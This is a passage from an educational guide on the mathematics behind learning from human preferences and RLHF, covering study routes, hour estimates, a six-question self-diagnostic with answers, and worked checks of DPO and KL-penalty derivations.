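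These examples are well-known successes, so we can't use them to judge whether an hour of theory produces more than an hour of experiments. They do suggest that experiments are good for finding failures that are visible in a model's output or in a separate measure of quality, and that derivations are most useful when the code runs and the numbers look reasonable but don't mean what researchers assumed.

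### AI systems that write code and proofs

AI has made some engineering skills less scarce. MATS reports that some teams at leading AI companies say their processes have "completely changed" in three years, and that teams are moving towards agents that implement entire features without help. In January 2026, The Cognitive Revolution reported that demand for Iterators was starting to change as organisations grew and coding agents made it easier to succeed in AI research without strong engineering skills.

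Even a student who concentrates on theory needs enough engineering to judge code, including code written by an agent. MATS's interviewees said that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than junior engineers do, because they notice badly designed code and correct it. Junior engineers often accept the code uncritically, and others later have to rewrite it. The organisations expect to need fewer junior people to carry out technical tasks, and more people who can direct AI systems and check their work.

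Mathematics helps a programmer check code written by an agent. Suppose an agent writes the KL penalty for a training run. Published pseudocode has contained the wrong gradient, so the agent may well copy the mistake. The natural test, setting the policy equal to the reference policy and checking that the average gradient is zero, doesn't reveal the mistake, because every version discussed in the section on optimisation passes it, including the one that applies no penalty at all. A better test uses a policy that differs from the reference, as in that section's two-response exercise, where both faulty versions give the wrong average gradient. With only two responses, the programmer can calculate the average exactly, so sampling noise can't hide the error.

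AI systems also write proofs, so theory has no special protection from automation. Proof assistants such as Lean can check whether a formal proof follows from its assumptions, but not whether those assumptions describe real labellers. For example, Kang's exponential learning rate depends on the best answer having a clear margin, which is unlikely for a chatbot, and checking the proof would not reveal this. Students who don't plan to prove new results can probably spend less time on proof techniques and more on reading assumptions and building small counterexamples.

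AI tutors strengthen the case for learning mathematics as you need it. Lambert told students in May 2026 that AI agents had made all the material in his RLHF course "very accessible", and he encouraged them to skip videos and go out of order. A reply under Iliad's announcement told someone that their background was sufficient and that "Claude can fill in the rest". Nanda thought his MATS fellows had become strikingly better within six months, and he attributed a good part of this to better language models.

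ARENA's data fit this account but don't prove it. Participants' estimates of how long they would need to learn the transformers and interpretability week's material on their own fell from 3.5 weeks in ARENA 6.0 to 3.2 in ARENA 7.0 and 2.4 in ARENA 8.0. Better AI tutors could explain the fall, but so could the latest group's greater academic experience.

A tutor is most useful to someone who knows what to ask. Anyone who asks whether scores are comparable across prompts can get a good explanation, but an engineer who has never considered the question may set a single threshold for all prompts. An agent reviewing the code might raise the issue unprompted, but it would be unwise to rely on that. It therefore makes sense to learn to recognize the main failures early and leave some of the derivations until a project needs them.

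Students also have to guard against tutors that agree too easily. Nanda suggests explaining a technique to a language model, with a relevant survey paper in its context, and asking for criticism. He recommends presenting the explanation as someone else's to get honest feedback. In mathematics, a student can also test an answer with numbers. For example, a student who is told that the two directions of KL divergence are interchangeable can calculate both for a policy that produces each of two responses half the time. With reference probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, the results are close, at 0.22 and 0.19. With reference probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99, they are 1.61 and 0.64.

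### If there is little time

Some people argue that powerful AI may arrive so soon that nobody has time for long preparation. In January 2026 Kidd used forecasts from the website Metaculus to give 2033 as a reasonable median date for artificial general intelligence, with about a 20 per cent chance of its arriving by 2028. Such forecasts are very uncertain, but they make a ten-year plan to master the foundations hard to defend.

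Suppose someone has T months before AI systems take over their kind of work, and spending p of those months on study would make their work in the remaining months more valuable by a fraction g. Study is worthwhile if (T − p)(1 + g) is greater than T, which means g must be greater than p/(T − p).

| Time left | Gain needed to justify one month of study | Gain needed to justify one year of study |
|---|---|---|
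| 2 years | 4% | 100% |
| 6 years | 1.4% | 20% |

If someone has two years left, a year of mathematics would have to double the value of their later work to make up for the lost time. A month would need to improve it by only about 4 per cent, which it could do by preventing about a month of experiments on a badly chosen objective. This assumes that every month of work matters equally. The required gains are higher if early work matters more, and lower if the person can do useful research while studying.

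Iliad has responded to short timelines by enrolling people sooner. It cited short timelines as its reason for launching three more fellowship groups in 2026, and it cut its August course from four weeks to three. It continued to select applicants for mathematical strength.

Kidd also thinks research with a distant payoff is worth pursuing. If AI systems eventually do most alignment research, they might do decades of work in a much shorter time, and he expects this handover to be easier if people understand the problems better beforehand. Some researchers reply that any AI system capable of this work would already be dangerous. If Kidd is right, people will still have to state the problems precisely and judge whether the answers solve them. For reward learning, that includes deciding whose preferences a score should represent, and a correct proof about the wrong objective would not help them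 decide.

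## Choosing an order and checking readiness

It's easier to start from a paper than from a list of subjects. The learner can pick a paper they want to use, study the mathematics its main result depends on, and then return to the paper. Each of the six subjects could take a whole degree to study, so a learner who starts from a list has no clear place to stop.

### Working backwards from a paper

1. Choose a paper and write down the one result you want from it, such as a loss function, a bound or a warning.
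2. Start at that result and trace the argument back to the assumptions. Next to each step, write the mathematical fact that justifies it.
3. Try each step with small numbers. Cross out the ones you can already do.
4. For each remaining step, read the shortest explanation you can find, do one exercise, and go back to the paper.
5. Stop when you can derive the result on a blank page and name an assumption that it would fail without.

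The table applies the second step to three papers from earlier sections: Rafailov and colleagues on DPO, Zhu and colleagues on pessimism, and Ge and colleagues on voting axioms.

| Paper | Step | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Model the labeller's choice | Logistic function, maximum likelihood |
| DPO | Find the best policy | Expectations; KL divergence is never negative |
| DPO | Write the reward in terms of the policy | Logarithms; constants that comparisons can't determine |
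| DPO | Compute the gradient | Chain rule |
| Zhu | Score responses by their features | Inner products (multiply matching entries and add) |
| Zhu | Bound the error in the fitted weights | Second derivatives of the likelihood, covariance matrices, concentration inequalities |
| Zhu | Find a policy's worst plausible reward | Minimising a linear function over an ellipsoid |
| Zhu | Compare ways of using rankings | Plackett–Luce model, Fisher information |
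| Zhu | Extend the result to several steps | Markov decision processes |
| Ge | Describe which weights give which ranking | Inner products, half-spaces |
| Ge | Define the fitting rule | Convex functions, and minima that a function approaches but never reaches |
| Ge | State the axioms | Pareto optimality, majority preference |
| Ge | Build the counterexample | Continuity: a tiny change to the data barely moves the best fit |
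| Ge | Compute the alternative rule | Copeland scores, linear programming |

All three papers use the Bradley–Terry model, so learners should study choice models first. The DPO paper is the best to start with because it requires the least additional mathematics. Only Zhu and colleagues use Markov decision processes, and a reader who works with single responses can skip that extension. No step in the table requires measure theory.

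Ge and colleagues' paper is harder to start with because the proof of its main theorem covers a whole class of loss functions at once. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) briefly restates the definitions and the theorem. Hollender and Kraiczy also give a smaller example with one annotator and three responses, in which the fitted weight vector must have length 1. Suppose the annotator's own weights are (0.5, 1), and the responses P, Q and R have features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.01). The annotator scores them 0.5, 0 and 0.005, so R should rank above Q. But the Bradley–Terry fit has weights of about (1, 0.004), which put R below Q. Because P differs from Q and R mainly in the first feature, fitting P's comparisons with them well puts almost all of the vector's length into the first weight. A student can confirm the fit on a computer by trying every angle for the weight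 vector.

### Three routes and their hours

Stanford's textbook *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* suggests a pace for a ten-week quarter: two weeks each for Chapters 1 (choice models) and 2 (estimation), one and a half for Chapter 3 (choosing comparisons), two and a half for Chapter 4 (decisions), and one each for Chapters 5 (aggregation) and 6 (whose preferences count). The course based on the book, CS329H, has two 80-minute lectures a week. Stanford gives no figure for study outside class, but if we assume two hours per hour of lecture, a common convention at American universities, the work takes 8 hours a week, or 80 hours for the whole book.

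The hours below are estimates based on that 8-hour week. The textbook's pacing gives 44 hours for choice models (16 + 16 + 12 for Chapters 1 to 3) and 8 hours for social choice on the experimenting route. The other entries are judgements about how many such weeks, or parts of a week, to spend on each subject.

| Subject | Implementing | Experimenting | Proving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice models | 16 | 44 | 44 |
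| KL-regularised optimisation | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Markov decision processes | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Statistical learning theory | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Utility theory | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Social choice | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| Total hours | 40 | 80 | 128 |

At ten hours a week, the routes take about 4, 8 and 13 weeks. Someone who needs three hours of private study per lecture hour would take a third longer. The estimates leave out programming practice, projects and the background knowledge assumed in the first section. They could also be wrong for individual chapters. *Aggregation*, the fifth chapter of the Stanford textbook, comes with a plan for four 50-minute lectures and a discussion, which is more than the 2 hours 40 minutes in its allotted week.

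Someone who will implement training should start with choice models and study them until they can derive the loss for one comparison and explain which constants the data cannot determine. The core of Chapter 1 and the maximum likelihood part of Chapter 2 are enough for this. They should study KL-regularised optimisation next. The appendix to the DPO paper derives the best policy in about a page, and the learner should then code the penalty and test its gradient. For Markov decision processes, they need returns, discounting and the policy gradient, and Chapter 4 has an optional section on the foundations of reinforcement learning. They should spend the last 8 hours working through one example of failure from each remaining subject: a high score based on four comparisons, a Bradley–Terry score mistaken for a utility, and a reward model whose ranking contradicts the majority's preference. They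 can leave Bayesian estimation, bandits and proofs of regret bounds until later.

An experimenter has to put error bars on scores and decide which comparisons to buy, so they need to study choice models in more depth. This means reading Chapters 1 to 3, including the sections of Chapter 1 beyond Bradley–Terry, which Stanford marks as optional. Learning theory should come next, while the statistics are fresh. The textbook has no chapter on generalisation bounds, but it recommends *Learning from Data* by Abu-Mostafa, Magdon-Ismail and Lin, which focuses on what conclusions finite data can support. KL-regularised optimisation, Markov decision processes, social choice and utility theory come after that. Most of Chapter 4 can wait unless the experiment collects new comparisons while the policy trains.

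Someone who wants to prove results should begin with the same chapters and then specialise. A result like Zhu and colleagues' needs concentration inequalities and lower bounds, and one like Ge and colleagues' needs convexity and social choice. A person interested only in voting rules could cut learning theory to 8 hours, for a total of 104. Chapters 2 and 3 of Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* cover convex sets and functions, and Stanford suggests Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* for depth in social choice. These hours should be enough to follow a proof and test its assumptions. Producing a new proof usually takes much longer, and we can't estimate how long from course loads.

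Two of the six subjects require further reading from other sources. Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, also on Stanford's list, has chapters on utility theory and Markov decision processes. *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of Lambert's *RLHF Book*, introduces the assumptions about preferences that RLHF relies on. For social choice, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* is a free introduction that includes Arrow's theorem.

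Stanford also suggests four reading routes of its own. The hours use the same 8-hour week.

| Reader | Chapters | Estimated hours |
|---|---|---|
| Practitioner, or a course in applied AI | 1, 2 and 4 | 52 |
| Background in discrete choice | Skim 1, then 2 and 4 | 36, plus the skim |
| Strong background in machine learning | 2 to 4 | 48 |
| Interest in society and theory | 1, 5 and 6 | 32 |

The practitioner's route is good preparation for recommender systems and other settings where the system keeps learning from choices. It is less suited to RLHF on a fixed dataset because it spends 20 of its 52 hours on Chapter 4 and none on aggregation. None of the first three routes includes Chapter 5, so their readers could pool annotators' labels without realizing that this is a form of voting. Adding the chapter's first lecture, which covers voting rules and the impossibility theorems in 50 minutes,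 would address the most serious part of this gap. Chapter 1 is also worth reading for machine learning specialists, since the limits of the choice model are probably the part they know least.

Each chapter has exercises at three levels of difficulty. Stanford's *Teaching Materials* adds four problem sets, but they cover only Chapters 1 to 4. For Chapters 5 and 6, a learner has to rely on the exercises in the chapters themselves.

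### A six-question diagnostic

A learner should answer these questions without notes before choosing how many hours to spend on each subject, and again at the end of their study. Each answer needs a reason or a numerical example.

1. A labeller prefers A to B 80 per cent of the time. What score difference does the Bradley–Terry model imply?
2. You add 0.2 to the reward for every response to one prompt. In a separate task, an agent can finish for a reward of 1 or keep moving for nothing, with a discount factor of 0.9, and you add 0.2 to the reward for every step. Can either change the best policy?
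3. You halve β in the KL-regularised objective. What happens to the factor by which the reward tilts each response's probability, before normalisation?
4. An error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. How much more data do you need to halve it?
5. A person ranks gambles by expected utility. If you cube every utility, will the new numbers always predict the same choices among gambles?
6. A majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and another prefers C to A. Can one score per answer match all three?

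| Question | Answer | Wrong answers and what they indicate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 | 0.6: subtracting probabilities, or using base-10 logarithms. 0.84: using Thurstone's normal noise. Review choice models. |
| 2 | Only the bonus per step can | "Neither": treating a bonus per step as a harmless constant. Review Markov decision processes. "Both": not knowing which constants cancel. Review KL-regularised optimisation. |
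| 3 | It is squared | "It doubles": treating the exponential as linear. Review KL-regularised optimisation. |
| 4 | Four times as much | "Twice as much": forgetting the square root. Review concentration inequalities. |
| 5 | No | "Yes, because the order stays the same": confusing a ranking with a utility for gambles. Review utility theory. |
| 6 | No | "Yes, with more data or a larger model": mistaking a conflict for an estimation error. Review social choice. |

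In question 2, finishing at once becomes worth 1.2, while moving forever becomes worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, so the agent never finishes. The constant for the prompt is harmless because it raises every response's reward equally. In question 3, the tilting factors of 1, 2.72 and 7.39 become 1, 7.39 and 54.6. Someone who answers "twice" to question 4 may be thinking of the regret bounds that shrink like 1/n, so it helps to ask which bound they mean.

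For question 5, cubing a utility of 0.7 gives 0.34. Under the cubed utilities, the person would trade that outcome for an even chance of the best outcome (1) or the worst (0), which has an expected utility of 0.5. Under the original utilities, they would refuse the trade because 0.7 is greater than 0.5.

An implementer should be able to answer the first three questions before writing training code, and an experimenter should be able to answer all six. Someone who guesses on questions 5 and 6 has a one in four chance of getting both right, so the reasons matter more than the answers. Someone preparing to write proofs should also prove each answer, then find a change to the assumptions that makes it false. These are only spot checks, and a learner who passes may still be unable to read Zhu and colleagues' paper. The final test is to derive the result they chose at the start.

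### How preparation goes wrong

The most common danger in working backwards from a paper is following its dependencies too far. If the paper depends on five ideas, and each idea at every level depends on five more, three levels contain 155 topics. Ge and colleagues, for example, cite a book on convex analysis for the fact that a convex function is continuous. A reader who wants to use their theorem can draw a convex curve, see why it can't jump, and move on, while someone who starts the book may never return to the paper. A time limit helps. A learner who still doesn't understand a dependency after 8 hours can accept the fact as given, write it down as a gap, and see whether the rest of the argument makes sense.

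A learner can also move too fast and memorise a formula without its conditions. The link between Bradley–Terry fitting and the Borda count is easy to misuse in this way. Stanford warns that it may not hold in practice, partly because annotation pipelines often oversample some kinds of response, such as long or controversial ones. In the five-annotator example from the section on social choice, B scored 1.55 and A scored 1.24 when every pair was compared equally often. If the team compares A with B ten times as often as it compares the other pairs, the scores swap and A wins, even though nobody's preferences have changed. It helps to write the conditions on the same line as the formula, with an example that breaks each one.

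Published derivations contain mistakes too, and a reader who only follows the algebra may copy them. The DPO paper's main text correctly weights each comparison's gradient by the logistic function of the rejected response's implicit reward minus the preferred response's, but the last line of the derivation in an appendix reverses the subtraction. If the preferred response's implicit reward is higher by 0.8, the correct weight is 0.31, but the reversed formula gives 0.69. As this lead grows, the correct weight falls towards zero and the reversed one rises towards 1, so training with the reversed formula would give the most weight to pairs the model had already learned.

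You can check this with a few lines of code. Raising the lead from 0.80 to 0.81 lowers the loss from 0.3711 to 0.3680, a slope of −0.31. A check at the start of training would miss the mistake, because the policy still equals the reference policy and both formulas give 0.5. The mistake doesn't affect teams that let PyTorch differentiate the loss, but it would affect anyone who codes the gradient by hand.

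Even running code isn't enough if it tests the wrong claim. According to Stanford's chapter, DPO raises each response's probability, relative to the reference policy, in proportion to its Borda score. The chapter's code checks only whether ranking responses by this increase gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score. The rankings match when the Bradley–Terry model is correct, but the increases aren't proportional to the scores. In the three-response example from the section on optimisation, with β = 1, the policy raises C's probability 7.4 times as much as A's. Their Borda scores, measured as win rates against responses drawn from the reference policy, are 76 per cent for C and 35 per cent for A (counting a response drawn against itself as half a win), a ratio of only 2.1. Halving β shows the problem without this arithmetic, since it changes the policy but not how often people prefer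 one response to another.

Testing statements on examples is a good way to find false ones, though it can't prove a theorem. A student who tries each new formula on two or three responses, using values that aren't all equal, will catch many such errors, including their own.
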